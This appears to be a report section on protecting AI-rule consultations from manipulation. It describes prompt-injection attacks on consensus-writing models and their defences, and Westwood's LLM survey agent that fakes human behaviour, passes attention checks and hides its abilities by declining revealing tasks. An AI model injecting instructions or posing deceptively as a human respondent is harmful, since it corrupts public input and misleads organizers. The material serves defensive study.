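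The researchers tested three small models: Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, GPT-4.1 Nano and Apertus 8B. They counted an attack as successful if the statement's position changed, even in a direction the attacker didn't want. They included only cases where the model had originally matched the majority of the group.

With Llama, attacks succeeded between 26% and 39% of the time on most policy topics. Success depended more on the attack's style than on the topic. Across the models, direct orders and claims that the group could never agree worked 35% to 52% of the time, compared with 25% to 32% for emotional appeals and invented statistics. In tests on groups of 5 to 40 Swiss political candidates, a single attack sometimes succeeded even in groups of more than 30.

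These figures probably overstate how often the models obeyed an instruction. Replacing one opinion in a group of five also removes an honest opinion and adds apparent support for one side. In a group split three to two, that alone can change the majority, so even a model that ignored every instruction might reasonably change its statement. The models were also small, so the percentages are weak evidence about the strongest models available now.

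### Defences for slates that use a model

Gudiño and colleagues combined three defences. First, a separate model deletes any answer in which it detects injected instructions. It caught 99.3% of the hostile texts in their training data and flagged none of the honest ones. Software then replaces each remaining answer with a label for its position and a short list of reasons, so the model that writes the consensus never receives the participant's words. Finally, the researchers trained the consensus-writing model to follow the majority.

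The first two steps reduced the success rate to between 1.8% and 11.8%, and the training reduced it to between 0% and 1.9%. But these figures exclude every case in which the statement was ambiguous before or after the attack, and the rates were much higher when the researchers included those cases. The excluded cases matter because an attacker who wants to block a clear rule may be satisfied with an ambiguous one.

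The attacks also came from a fixed set of 40 texts, all in ordinary language. Gudiño and colleagues warn that attackers who know about the detector may evade it, and that it does little against texts written as code-like strings for machines. The summaries can lose nuance or introduce reasons the participant never gave. Training a model to follow the majority suits a single consensus statement but would defeat the purpose of a proportional slate, which is supposed to include what minorities want.

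Fish and colleagues' procedure offers some protection against injections, although they designed it for other reasons. They found that a single request to GPT-4 gave unstable results, which depended on the wording and on the order of the participants, so they had the model write several candidate statements from different subsets of participants and then chose among them using predicted ratings. The model predicts each person's ratings from that person's own answers, so an injection in those answers should affect only that person's predicted ratings. An injection could still corrupt a candidate statement, but the candidate would then have to score well with a quota of other participants. A statement that most people dislike would probably fail, while one with a small change in wording that suits the attacker might not.

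Organizers can reduce the risk further by using the model only to draft statements. Participants would vote on the drafts, and an ordinary proportional rule would choose the slate from their real votes. Gudiño and colleagues suggest a similar process in which people choose among summaries of earlier opinions before a model writes the final text. They also suggest writing statements for small groups first and combining them later, so that one hostile answer reaches fewer people's opinions.

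Grossi gives another reason to keep the model out of the final choice. Nobody can realistically retrace how a large language model arrives at a particular answer, so organizers can't fully justify the result to a participant who questions it. With PAV or equal shares, anyone who has the ballots can recalculate the slate. They can also remove suspicious accounts and see which statements drop out.

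## Fake respondents in online panels

Anthropic and CIP's 2023 exercise and the chatbot study by Fish and colleagues both recruited participants through survey companies. In exercises like these, the company's checks largely determine how hard it is for an attacker to vote through extra accounts.

### How panels recruit and screen

A commercial panel is a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys for money, often a dollar or two for a short one. Most panels are opt-in, so anyone can apply. When a client orders a survey, the company offers it to members until it has enough people of each age, gender, region and so on. These quotas make the sample resemble the population on the chosen traits, but it still isn't a random sample.

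*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* describes a typical procedure for screening respondents. In December 2021, the researchers interviewed American adults through the survey company Lucid, which filled quotas for geography and demographics. They turned away anyone who failed the opening attention checks, which are questions with an obvious right answer or an instruction such as "select disagree". They also excluded people who finished in under three minutes, which left 8,221 respondents. These checks catch inattentive respondents, but someone who wants to change the result will read the questions carefully and pass.

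An attacker's accounts can also accept invitations more often than honest members do. Suppose a panel has 100,000 accounts, and honest members accept one invitation in ten. If the attacker's accounts accept every invitation, the attacker needs about 500 of them to expect 50 of the 1,050 places in the common example. If everyone accepted at the same rate, the attacker would need about 4,800.

Organizers can avoid fake respondents by drawing addresses at random and inviting the people who live there, so that nobody can volunteer. *Public opinion trends in American society* argues that AI respondents are a much greater threat where they can opt in than where researchers choose the participants beforehand. Random sampling usually costs more, which is why many researchers use opt-in panels.

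### People who answer for money

Much of the bad data in online surveys comes from real people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Leib Litman, a co-founder of the recruitment company CloudResearch, and colleagues. They showed pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as eggplant and brinjal, to workers with a record of poor answers on Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The workers gave the Indian name 96% of the time. The team then invited respondents who looked like bots to video interviews and found that the interviewees were human.

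Litman also found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold MTurk worker IDs. An attacker could therefore buy established accounts instead of spending months building them up.

The problematic respondents said yes more often than no, perhaps because answering yes often qualifies people for further surveys. This can make rare behaviour or opinions look common. In 2020, an online study by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suggested that some Americans were drinking bleach to prevent Covid-19, but attempts to replicate it revealed serious problems with the data. In the running example, fifty people who agreed with everything would raise support for the unpopular statement Q as much as a bloc that wanted it adopted, but they would also raise support for Q's rivals.

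Sometimes the panel company itself invents the answers. In April 2025, US prosecutors unsealed charges against eight people in a case involving two market research companies, Op4G and Slice. According to *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire), senior staff began arranging fabricated survey data in 2014. They paid recruits, whom they called "ants", to pose as genuine survey takers. The ants were told how to answer screening questions and how long to stay on a survey, and some defendants encouraged them to hide their locations with VPNs.

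The companies billed clients more than $10 million for work that contained fraudulent data. The same office's *Third Man Pleads Guilty* adds that false data generated about 90% of their revenue in more recent years. Three defendants had pleaded guilty by March 2026. One defendant's guilty plea doesn't establish the guilt of the others.

The fraudsters often mixed real answers with invented ones, a practice they called "scrambling the eggs", according to Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a 'gut punch' for researchers* (2026). David Victorson, a psychologist who had used Op4G for a study of mindfulness, learned from an FBI agent that there was no way to know how much of his data was fake. He collected all the data again, and his main findings held. Another team lost confidence in its study of young adults with cancer and asked the journal to retract it. Retraction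 Watch credits a whistleblower who joined Op4G in 2022 with exposing the scheme. Organizers of an AI consultation who rely on one supplier could be just as slow to notice this kind of fraud.

### Westwood's AI respondent

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that could complete online surveys as a fake respondent for about five cents each. One part reads the survey page and enters the answers, imitating human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. The other part is a language model, mainly OpenAI's o4-mini, which plays an invented person with a given age, education, income, state and party. It keeps track of its earlier answers, so a respondent who has claimed to be 88 doesn't later report driving young children to football practice. A single prompt of about 500 words instructs the model to answer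 as this person would, with no guidance on particular questions.

Westwood tested an AI survey respondent on 20 attention checks, using 300 invented people for each. It made ten errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also concealed its abilities, declining 97.7% of the time when given tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution.

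Adding one sentence to the prompt steered the program's answers. It named China as America's main military rival in 86.3% of trials, but in only 11.7% after Westwood told it never to answer negatively about China. An instruction to favour one party changed its answers about candidates but not its stated party affiliation, so organizers who compared the sample's party membership with the population's would not detect the manipulation.

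Westwood then took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, with 1,599 respondents on average, and calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers would have changed which candidate was ahead. Putting the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97. Westwood didn't insert fake answers into any real poll.

So few fake respondents are enough because the race was close. In a poll of 1,599 people, a one-point lead is 16 people, so 17 fake supporters of the other candidate reverse it. Statement P has a far larger lead in the common example, but its score under Polis's group-aware consensus (GAC) is close to the cutoff, so a similar number of fake accounts could block it.

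The 99.8% pass rate shows that the answers were convincing, but not that the program would have fooled a panel company watching the respondent's behaviour. To save time, Westwood usually had the model generate the answers without running the part of the program that imitates a person at a keyboard.

### Getting an AI respondent into a panel

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that fake respondents can pass one survey's checks much more easily than they can stay in a panel undetected. Litman compares the two tasks to taking money from a piggy bank and from a bank vault. Companies such as Prolific and CloudResearch record each member's devices and behaviour across surveys and look for accounts that act together.

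One of the reply's authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. PNAS, which had published Westwood's study, rejected the reply, but the distinction is still sound, and Westwood concedes that an attacker would have to acquire panel accounts and be sampled. The reply's complaint that Westwood withheld the code is less fair. Westwood published the code that generates the answers and held back only the scripts that submit them, to prevent misuse, although outsiders would need those scripts to test real panels.

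The best evidence on what happens in practice comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues' *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026). They gave 12 tests for detecting AI to 211 people in person, to several AI agents and to respondents from seven platforms. They kept the five tests that people rarely failed and ordinary commercial agents often failed. One checked for unnatural typing. Two others hid instructions in transparent text, which a person wouldn't see but an agent might follow.

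| Source of respondents | Respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| CloudResearch Standard/MTurk | 100 | 41.0% |

People who paste text or look up answers can also fail these tests, so the percentages are not counts of AI agents. The researchers chose the five tests partly because these 211 people rarely failed them, so the true false-alarm rate may be somewhat higher than 2.4%. Even at 2.4%, the tests would flag about 24 of the 1,000 honest participants in the common example.

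A study by Prolific found far fewer suspicious answers than Zhang and colleagues did. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a person probably hadn't written, compared with about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. Prolific funded the study and used its own detection tool. Westwood objected that outsiders can't examine the tool. The study also used only participants with high approval ratings, which may explain some of the difference. Both studies found MTurk much worse than the other platforms, so the choice of supplier matters a great deal.

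Zhang and colleagues also tried to beat their own tests. They gave agents an improved version of Westwood's prompt, and the tests caught every agent that worked without human help. Independent experts built six more agents without seeing the survey, and the tests caught all six. A seventh agent, whose designer knew exactly what the tests were, evaded them every time, although the designer didn't try to get past reCAPTCHA, a tool that looks for automated browsing. This agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for people, and each survey cost $6.23 to complete but paid $1.

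Someone who wants to change which rules an AI model follows doesn't need to make money from the survey, so this cost may not deter them. Fifty responses would cost about $310, plus the cost of building the agent and acquiring the accounts. The researchers find the cost reassuring because nobody could make money that way, but their recommendation to keep the tests secret and change them often offers better protection.

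### Detecting AI in a vote

A Polis-style vote gives organizers less to examine than an ordinary survey because participants mostly click "agree", "disagree" or "pass". In the study by Zhang and colleagues, unnatural typing was the best single sign of an AI agent, so organizers could also ask everyone to type a short answer. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends this, along with recording keystrokes, after finding that copying and pasting was a fairly reliable sign of AI use.

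The text itself is a weaker clue. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing detectors did little better than chance against agents that each played a consistent person. But the agents' behaviour across a whole survey still differed from people's. Combining several such clues raised the chance of ranking a random AI response as more suspicious than a random human one by an average of 14 percentage points, though an attacker can remove any one clue with a suitable prompt.

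Standard attention checks may soon be of little use against AI agents. The models read well, and *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) shows that agents can also solve some checks by using information in the survey page's code.

Westwood recommends that researchers ask panel companies how often they verify members' identities, how many surveys a member may take and whether they check for VPNs. Organizers of an AI consultation could set requirements on these points in their contract with a panel company.

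### Careless answers and directed answers

Fraudsters who only want the payment don't care which statements win, so they add noise if they click at random. An attacker who directs the answers adds bias. The rules examined so far differ greatly in how well they withstand each type of error.

Suppose fifty people join the common example and agree or disagree with each statement at random. They are spread across both opinion groups in proportion to each group's size, and their apparent viewpoint under the bridging score is neutral. The last column shows the effect a directed bloc of the same size can have.

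| Rule | Fifty random respondents | Fifty directed accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | P falls from 88% to 86% | P falls to 84% |
| GAC with a cutoff of 0.723 | P falls from 0.762 to 0.732 and stays on the list | P falls to 0.678 and drops off |
| Bridging score with a threshold of 0.40 | P falls from 0.46 to 0.45 | P falls to 0.42 |
| Quadratic voting with 275 statements | Votes cancel out on average | P fails and Q nearly passes |
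| Proportional slate with 75 places | Almost no effect | The bloc picks three statements |

Random answers do the most damage under GAC because they pull each group's agreement towards one half, and multiplying the groups compounds the loss. Pushing P below the cutoff would take about 66 random respondents, compared with 22 directed accounts. That many random respondents is not unusual. Justin Sulik, a researcher quoted by the Association for Psychological Science, expects 5% to 10% of online data to be junk, which would mean 53 to 111 such respondents for every 1,000 honest ones.

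People who rush through by clicking "pass" do even more harm, because Polis counts a pass against a statement. About 27 of them would be enough to push P below the cutoff. Organizers can avoid most of this damage by filling the list by rank instead of setting a fixed cutoff, since careless answers lower all the popular statements together and mostly don't change their order. Ranking gives little protection against directed answers, which lower only the chosen target.

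Random approvals rarely give an unpopular statement enough support to meet the quota for a place on a proportional slate, but they can still hurt a small minority by raising that quota. With 75 places, 200 random respondents would raise it from just over 13 people to 16, so a group of 14 that approves only its own statement would lose its guaranteed place.

AI agents that take surveys for money don't fit neatly into either category. Their owners may have no interest in the result, but as Westwood points out, the agents give coherent answers that lean in the same direction, which biases the result rather than just adding noise.

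Fake respondents may distort surveys about AI behaviour more than surveys on other subjects. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the tests rated it 2.47 on average, compared with 1.04 for everyone else. Some of them may have been people who used AI and sincerely thought it was acceptable. Respondents who have a chatbot answer for them probably have unusual views about chatbots, or submit the chatbot's views instead of their own.

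### Lying about age, education or region

Quotas give people a reason to lie about themselves. Suppose 1,000 people volunteer for 100 places, with half reserved for people without a degree. If only 200 volunteers lack a degree, each of them has a 25% chance of selection, while each graduate has about 6%. A graduate can roughly quadruple their chance by hiding their degree. An attacker who wants five places would need about 89 extra accounts that claim a degree, but only about 23 that claim no degree.

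Researchers have studied this problem in citizens' assemblies, where organizers select volunteers to discuss a public question. Selection is harder there because the members must meet quotas for several traits at once, so organizers use software designed to find groups that meet the quotas while keeping everyone's chances fairly equal. A common method, leximin, first makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. It does less to limit the highest chances, so someone who claims a rare combination of traits may be almost certain of a place.

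Bailey Flanigan and colleagues showed in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (2024) that leximin is highly vulnerable to volunteers who lie. They proposed methods that penalize high chances of selection more heavily. The most a volunteer can gain by lying then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n^(1−1/p), where n is the number of volunteers and a larger p means a heavier penalty. If p is 2, a pool a hundred times larger cuts the possible gain to about a tenth.

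Limiting only the highest selection chances can leave some honest volunteers with almost no chance of being selected. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) therefore proposes Goldilocks, a method that penalizes both very high and very low chances.

These methods limit what a person gains by lying but can't detect lies. They also don't prevent someone from volunteering many times, which is hard to do in an assembly that meets in person but much easier in an online vote.

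### Fake comments on net neutrality

An attacker doesn't have to get past recruitment when there is no panel. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake, Law&Crime reports. One fake comment supported the repeal in the name of Kenneth Langsam, a New Yorker who had died seven years earlier, according to beSpacific's *Fake Comments* (2021).

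A campaign funded by the broadband industry submitted about 8.5 million of the fake comments, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021) reports. Most of the rest came from one college student who opposed the repeal. The attorney general did not find that the broadband companies had broken New York law, but said their conduct raised serious concerns.

The FCC wasn't holding a vote, so the number of fake comments didn't decide the outcome. The same proportion in the common example would mean about 4,500 fake accounts alongside the 1,000 honest participants. If the fake accounts all worked together, they could easily win a simple majority for Q, but they would fall short of the 5,300 needed under GAC.

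Investigators took years to establish what had happened. The Benton Institute's *New York Office of the Attorney General* describes how they examined tens of thousands of internal emails, planning documents, bank records and invoices, and hundreds of millions of data records. An AI developer or a non-profit can't force a lobbying firm to hand over its emails, so it would probably have to rely on the votes and account data alone.

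Even a small open survey can attract fake responses. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey about foot care that opened in September 2025. The researchers expected about 60 responses and received 32 in the first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

### AI swarms

A sudden jump like that is easy to notice. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of attacks that would be much harder to spot, carried out by swarms of AI agents that work together, imitate human social behaviour and adapt as they go. In a consultation, such agents could build up different voting records, like the simulated accounts on Community Notes, and join at different times, so organizers who look for bursts of new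 accounts might miss them.

The article is a forecast about technology that could be combined in this way, not a study of a swarm that changed a vote's result. Its evidence includes research in which people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than human-written ones, and research suggesting that AI can produce propaganda without losing credibility. These findings concern persuasion, which an attacker doesn't need if the accounts can vote. Westwood's program is closer to what a consultation would face, but Westwood tested invented respondents one at a time, not a coordinated group inside a panel.

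Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that the impact of swarms is not predetermined. In a consultation, it depends largely on how easily the agents can get accounts. A swarm can easily vary its answers, but if every account requires a different verified person, the attacker still has to find one for each agent.

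## Identity checks and voting rules that tolerate fake accounts

Organizers who can't keep out every fake account would like a voting rule that makes extra accounts useless. A rule is called false-name-proof if no voter ever does better by casting additional votes under other names. Such rules exist, but their results hardly depend on what voters want.

### Why extra votes help under any useful rule

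Suppose three people choose between A and B by majority, and two of them prefer A. If B's only supporter opens two more accounts, B wins by three votes to two. Majority rule is therefore not false-name-proof.

Other rules have the same problem if they meet a modest requirement called participation, which means that nobody does better by not voting. When a new account casts the same ballot as an existing one, the votes look the same whether the accounts belong to one person or to two people with the same preferences. False-name-proofness requires that the second ballot not improve the outcome for one person with two accounts, and participation requires that it not make the outcome worse for a second person. The second ballot must therefore leave the outcome unchanged.

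The result can therefore depend on which ballots people cast, but not on how many people cast each one. If there are two options and both get votes, a rule that treats them alike has to choose by coin flip. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, point out that this would happen even if the vote were 100 to 1. In the common example, the popular statement P and the unpopular statement Q would each have a 50% chance of adoption.

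*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) identifies every rule that meets both requirements and treats all options alike when voters rank any number of options. Each rule has a fixed probability of ignoring the votes and picking an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and chooses the one that every voter prefers, or flips a coin if voters disagree. If there are ten options and every voter has the same favourite, that favourite wins at most 20% of the time, because four out of five draws leave it out.

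Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, studied rules that, unlike Conitzer's, don't use chance. They required only that nobody gain by casting exact copies of their own ballot. They proved that any such rule that also satisfies participation must treat all voters alike, but can't treat all options alike if voters may have any preferences.

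The options are a little better when voters can choose any number of statements and judge each one separately. Bonifacio and Fioravanti cite a 2024 result by Fioravanti and Massó for this case. If no voter can gain by lying or casting duplicate votes, and every combination of statements must be possible, then adopting each statement must require either just one supporter or unanimous support. In the common example, both P and Q are adopted if one supporter is enough, and neither is adopted if support must be unanimous.

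More rules become possible if some kinds of lying are allowed. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe one that counts each distinct ballot once and adopts every statement that appears on more than half of these. Fifty identical ballots would count as one. But an attacker could vary the fifty ballots on statements that don't matter to the attack. In a consultation with 275 statements, nearly every honest ballot would probably be unique, so fifty varied ballots would count as much as fifty honest ones.

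### Making accounts expensive

These results assume that extra accounts are free. Wagman and Conitzer also considered what happens if each person's first vote is free and every further vote has a price, c, which they measure as a fraction of what the voter would gain by winning. If there are two options and both have some votes, the most responsive false-name-proof rule gives the leading option this chance of winning:

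½ + c × (lead in votes), up to a maximum of 1

Each extra vote adds at most c to the chance that the voter's preferred option wins, so it is never worth more than it costs. If c is 0.01, an option that leads by 50 votes is certain to win. Leads tend to grow with the number of voters, and Wagman and Conitzer proved that in very large votes this rule almost always picks the majority's choice.

Statement P leads by 760 votes, so it is certain to pass if c is at least 1/1,520. For a person who would gain $1,000 by blocking P, this means each account must cost at least about 66 cents. For a company that would gain $1 million, each must cost at least about $660. If the company could get accounts for $3 each, the price of a month of phone service in the Community Notes study, the rule would have to lower P's chance of passing to 50.2% to remain false-name-proof.

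The price of an extra vote must be far higher if supporters of the same option can share it. In a group of 880 people, each member pays only 1/880 of the price, but all of them benefit. Under a rule that withstands such groups, P is certain to pass only if an extra vote costs about a quarter of what each person would gain by winning. If it costs a tenth of that gain, P has a 70% chance of passing, despite its 88% support.

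*The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) gives an example in which a reward of 10 is split equally among all registered identities, and each identity costs 0.1 to register. Someone facing three other identities ends up with 2.4 if they register once and 3.8 if they register twice. By the same formula, they would do best with 14 identities, ending up with about 6.8. A vote on an AI model's rules is unlikely to work this way, but the example shows that an entry price has to be judged against what the attacker has at stake.

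Mazorra Roig and Della Penna study rewards and auctions, but a proportional slate divides its places in much the same way. With 1,000 honest participants and 75 places, 14 fake accounts can secure one place, so a bloc gains whenever 14 accounts cost less than the place is worth to it.

In Wagman and Conitzer's model of charging for accounts, each person's first vote is free, for example because everyone already has one account for other reasons. But organizers who can't tell a person's first account from their fifth have to charge for all of them, and a fee high enough to deter a company would keep out most of the public.

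### Requiring more than a majority for change

A different approach accepts that extra accounts give their owner some influence, and limits what the owner can do with it. Gal Shahaf, Ehud Shapiro and Nimrod Talmon developed it for votes on whether to change the status quo. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, extended it to votes in which some people don't take part. In its strictest form, the approach asks for two things:

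- Safety means that fake accounts can't bring about a change unless a majority of honest people want it.
- Liveness means that honest people can bring about a change if they all want it, even if every fake account opposes it.

Let σ be the share of all accounts that are fake. If everyone votes, a rule is safe if a change needs more than this share of the votes:

½ + σ/2

Organizers get the same result by adding one imaginary vote for the status quo for every fake account and then using a simple majority.

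In the common example, 50 of the 1,050 accounts are fake, so σ is about 4.8% and the threshold is 52.4%, which means a change needs more than 550 votes. If it gets 551 and all 50 fake accounts voted for it, the other 501 votes came from a majority of the 1,000 honest participants.

P passes easily with 880 votes and Q fails with 100. If organizers always knew the number of fakes, Q could never pass, because each new account would add one vote for Q and raise the number of votes it needs by one. But this threshold also makes P easier to block, which takes 380 accounts instead of the just over 760 needed under a simple majority.

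The last column of the table shows how much honest support a change needs if every fake account votes against it:

| Share of accounts that are fake | Votes needed for change | Honest support needed if all fakes oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8% (50 of 1,050) | more than 52.4% | more than 55% |
| 10% | more than 55% | more than 61% |
| 20% | more than 60% | more than 75% |
| 30% | more than 65% | more than 93% |
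| 33.3% | more than 66.7% | impossible |

Meir and colleagues proved that no other rule can do better than this limit of one third. Suppose 1,000 honest voters and 500 fakes vote on a proposal, and it wins by 1,000 votes to 500. If all the honest voters support it and all the fakes oppose it, liveness requires its adoption. If instead 500 honest voters and all 500 fakes support it, the honest voters are evenly split, and safety requires keeping the status quo. The totals are the same in both cases, so no rule can meet both requirements.

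Organizers have to estimate σ, the share of accounts that are fake, for example by investigating a random sample. Gitcoin's estimate of 22.1% fake donors in round 14 would mean a threshold of about 61%. Roughly 80% of the 2017 comments on net neutrality were fake, so no threshold could have made a vote among those accounts both safe and live.

A raised threshold can fail in a close vote if organizers underestimate the share of fake accounts. Suppose 48% of 1,000 honest participants support a statement, and organizers set the threshold at 52.4% because they expect 50 fake accounts. A bloc of 93 fake accounts could then get the statement adopted, compared with 41 under a simple majority.

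The threshold also works better for separate yes-or-no decisions than for a ranked list. If several popular statements compete for a few places, they may all pass the threshold, and fifty accounts can still influence which ones get those places.

### When honest people don't vote

The guarantee is much harder to achieve when some people don't vote, because their opinions might differ from those of the people who do. If nothing is known about the non-voters, a rule can be both safe and live only when honest voters outnumber honest non-voters by more than twice the number of fakes. With 1,000 honest voters and 50 fakes, there must be fewer than 900 honest non-voters. An open national consultation on AI could not realistically meet this condition.

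The condition is much easier to meet if the honest people who vote are a random selection of all honest people. It then requires only that fake accounts cast less than a third of the votes, and the threshold for the common example remains 52.4%. A random selection can be unrepresentative by chance, so Meir and colleagues show only that safety holds with high probability.

This is a good argument for inviting a random sample, but most invited people may decline. If nine out of ten decline, the easier condition applies only when those who accept have much the same opinions as those who don't. People who accept an invitation to vote on AI may well be more interested in AI than those who decline.

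### What the status quo would be

The threshold protects whatever the organizers treat as the status quo, so the choice of status quo can matter as much as the threshold. Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Reality-Aware Social Choice*, argue that voters should always be able to choose the actual status quo, because otherwise the organizers can rule it out. When a country writes its first democratic constitution, Shapiro and Talmon take the status quo to be having no constitution. If voters prefer that to every draft, the drafters can return with better ones.

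An AI developer that already has a written document, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec, would probably treat the current text as the status quo. A supermajority requirement would then protect rules that company staff wrote and the public never approved. In the common example, 550 of the 1,000 honest participants could vote to remove one of those rules and still fail if the fifty fake accounts wanted to keep it. This favours the developer and any company or lobby that is happy with the existing text.

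On a new subject, the status quo might be to have no written rule. The model's behaviour then depends on its training, and the developer can change that behaviour without a vote, so choosing "no rule" leaves the decision to the developer.

If consultations are repeated, organizers could instead treat the public's last list as the status quo. This would protect earlier choices from new fake accounts, but it would also protect any statement that a bloc had already installed. Suppose 520 of 1,000 honest participants want to remove such a statement and 480 want to keep it. If the fifty fake accounts vote to keep it, removal gets 520 of 1,050 votes and fails.

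Shapiro and Talmon expect the status quo to change over time, both through votes and for outside reasons. A developer that rewrites its document halfway through a consultation changes the text that voters are comparing proposals with. Organizers can avoid this by publishing, before voting opens, the exact text that stays in force if a proposal fails.

The whole approach depends on the assumption that wrongly keeping the status quo does less harm than wrongly changing it. This is reasonable when the current rules work tolerably well, but harder to defend to members of the patients' association if a current rule on medical advice harms them.

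### Idena and rented identities

Identity checks are meant to keep the share of fake accounts low. The most ambitious are proof-of-personhood systems, designed to give every person exactly one account. *Compressed to 0*, by Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, studies one such system, a blockchain network called Idena, from its launch in August 2019 to May 2022.

Every one to three weeks, Idena's members all had to solve six picture puzzles within the same two minutes, so one person could rarely pass the test for two accounts and hardly ever for three. According to the study, no bots passed in this period. Members who passed earned tokens, and the network locked a fifth of each account's earnings. Withdrawing the locked tokens ended the account's verified status, which discouraged people from buying accounts because the seller could withdraw the tokens right after the sale.

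Idena thus verified that its members were human and nearly all unique. But the network's records showed groups of accounts sending their earnings to the same address at the same time. Operators had recruited people to solve the puzzles but controlled the accounts through the secret keys, which work like passwords. Some participants used altered software that hid their keys from them. An operator in Russia admitted in 2020 to recruiting more than 500 people, and another in Indonesia had over 1,400 paid accounts.

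By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts, and three of them controlled about 19%. The rewards that made this worthwhile were often only $2 to $14 per account per round of puzzles, enough to cover local wages in Russia and Indonesia.

Ohlhaver and colleagues have good evidence that the operators held the keys. In all 31 of the largest pools, accounts acted simultaneously or one right after another, or passed their earnings to the operator in ways that suggest outside control. The evidence that most participants didn't understand what they were giving up is weaker. It rests partly on the absence of complaints and of advertising for key-holding services, and some participants may have been glad to leave the technical work to someone else. Two of the three researchers hold Idena's tokens, and one of those two founded the network. Those two had an interest in defending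 the later redesign, but little reason to exaggerate the original design's failure.

For voting, whether participants decided how to vote matters more than whether they understood the arrangement. An operator who holds the keys to 500 accounts can cast 500 identical votes, even if each account belongs to a different person.

However, controlling 40% of Idena's accounts brought less than 40% of the votes. In March 2021, the network began to let accounts join a pool openly, which saved operators the expense of running separate software for each account but gave the whole pool a single vote. By May 2022, accounts outside any pool made up only about 27% of the total but had about 89% of the votes.

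This worked because the operators cared more about the rewards than about the votes. A bloc in an AI consultation would care more about the votes and would never declare itself a pool. If 40% of the accounts in a consultation followed one plan, they would exceed the one-third limit even if every account had passed an identity check. Organizers who calculate a threshold should therefore count rented accounts as well as invented ones, though rented accounts would be very hard to detect.

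Idena peaked at only 15,778 accounts, but larger systems face similar problems. Worldcoin, which scans people's irises and hopes to support votes on AI governance, had more than three million participants by late 2023. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite reports from that year of people selling verified Worldcoin accounts, allegedly for as little as $30. They argue that a system with such sales may still be vulnerable to identity renting, which spread on Idena after the network had made selling difficult.

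### Why one account per person isn't enough

An identity check can show that fifty accounts belong to fifty people, but not that those people decided for themselves how to vote. At $2 each, the lowest Idena reward, paying fifty people to vote as instructed would cost $100. Participants in a consultation limited to American adults would expect more, but $20 each would still total only $1,000. An attacker could also have a real person pass the identity check and an AI respondent cast the votes.

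Buying votes is riskier if the buyer can't confirm how people voted. Organizers can keep individual ballots secret and let participants change their votes privately until the deadline, so someone who takes the money can still vote as they like. This doesn't help if the buyer holds the participant's login, as Idena's operators did, or watches the participant's screen until voting closes.

Ohlhaver and colleagues conclude that organizers can't deal with fake accounts and collusion separately, and they recommend bridging rules. They also mention discounting correlated votes, but one such discount made attacks easier in the common example.

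### Open links, verified accounts and random samples

Organizers can let anyone vote through an open link, require verified accounts, or invite a random sample from a list. In this table, the sample comes from a list of a million names, and 1,050 people take part.

| | Open link | Verified accounts | Invited random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stops | At most, casual repeat voting | One person voting through many accounts | Also stops people from volunteering in order to sway the vote |
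| What the attacker needs for fifty votes | Fifty browser sessions or cheap accounts | Fifty people willing to sell or follow instructions | About 48,000 names on the list, or 5,000 if only one honest invitee in ten accepts |
| What it costs the organizers | Very little | A check on every participant, plus appeals | A good list, invitations, reminders and usually payment |
| Whom it excludes | People who don't hear about it or have no time | People without the right documents or devices, or unwilling to share their data | Everyone who isn't drawn or isn't on the list |

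An open link is good enough for gathering ideas but is a poor basis for a binding vote, because the organizers don't know σ, the share of voting accounts that are fake.

Strict checks also exclude real participants. At the error rate of Gitcoin's round 14, about one in six, they would exclude about 167 of the 1,000 honest participants in the common example, more than three times the number of accounts in the bloc. If these errors were spread evenly, support for P would stay near 88%. They would do more damage if they fell mainly on one group, such as recent immigrants without the accepted documents, because that group's opinions would then disappear from the result.

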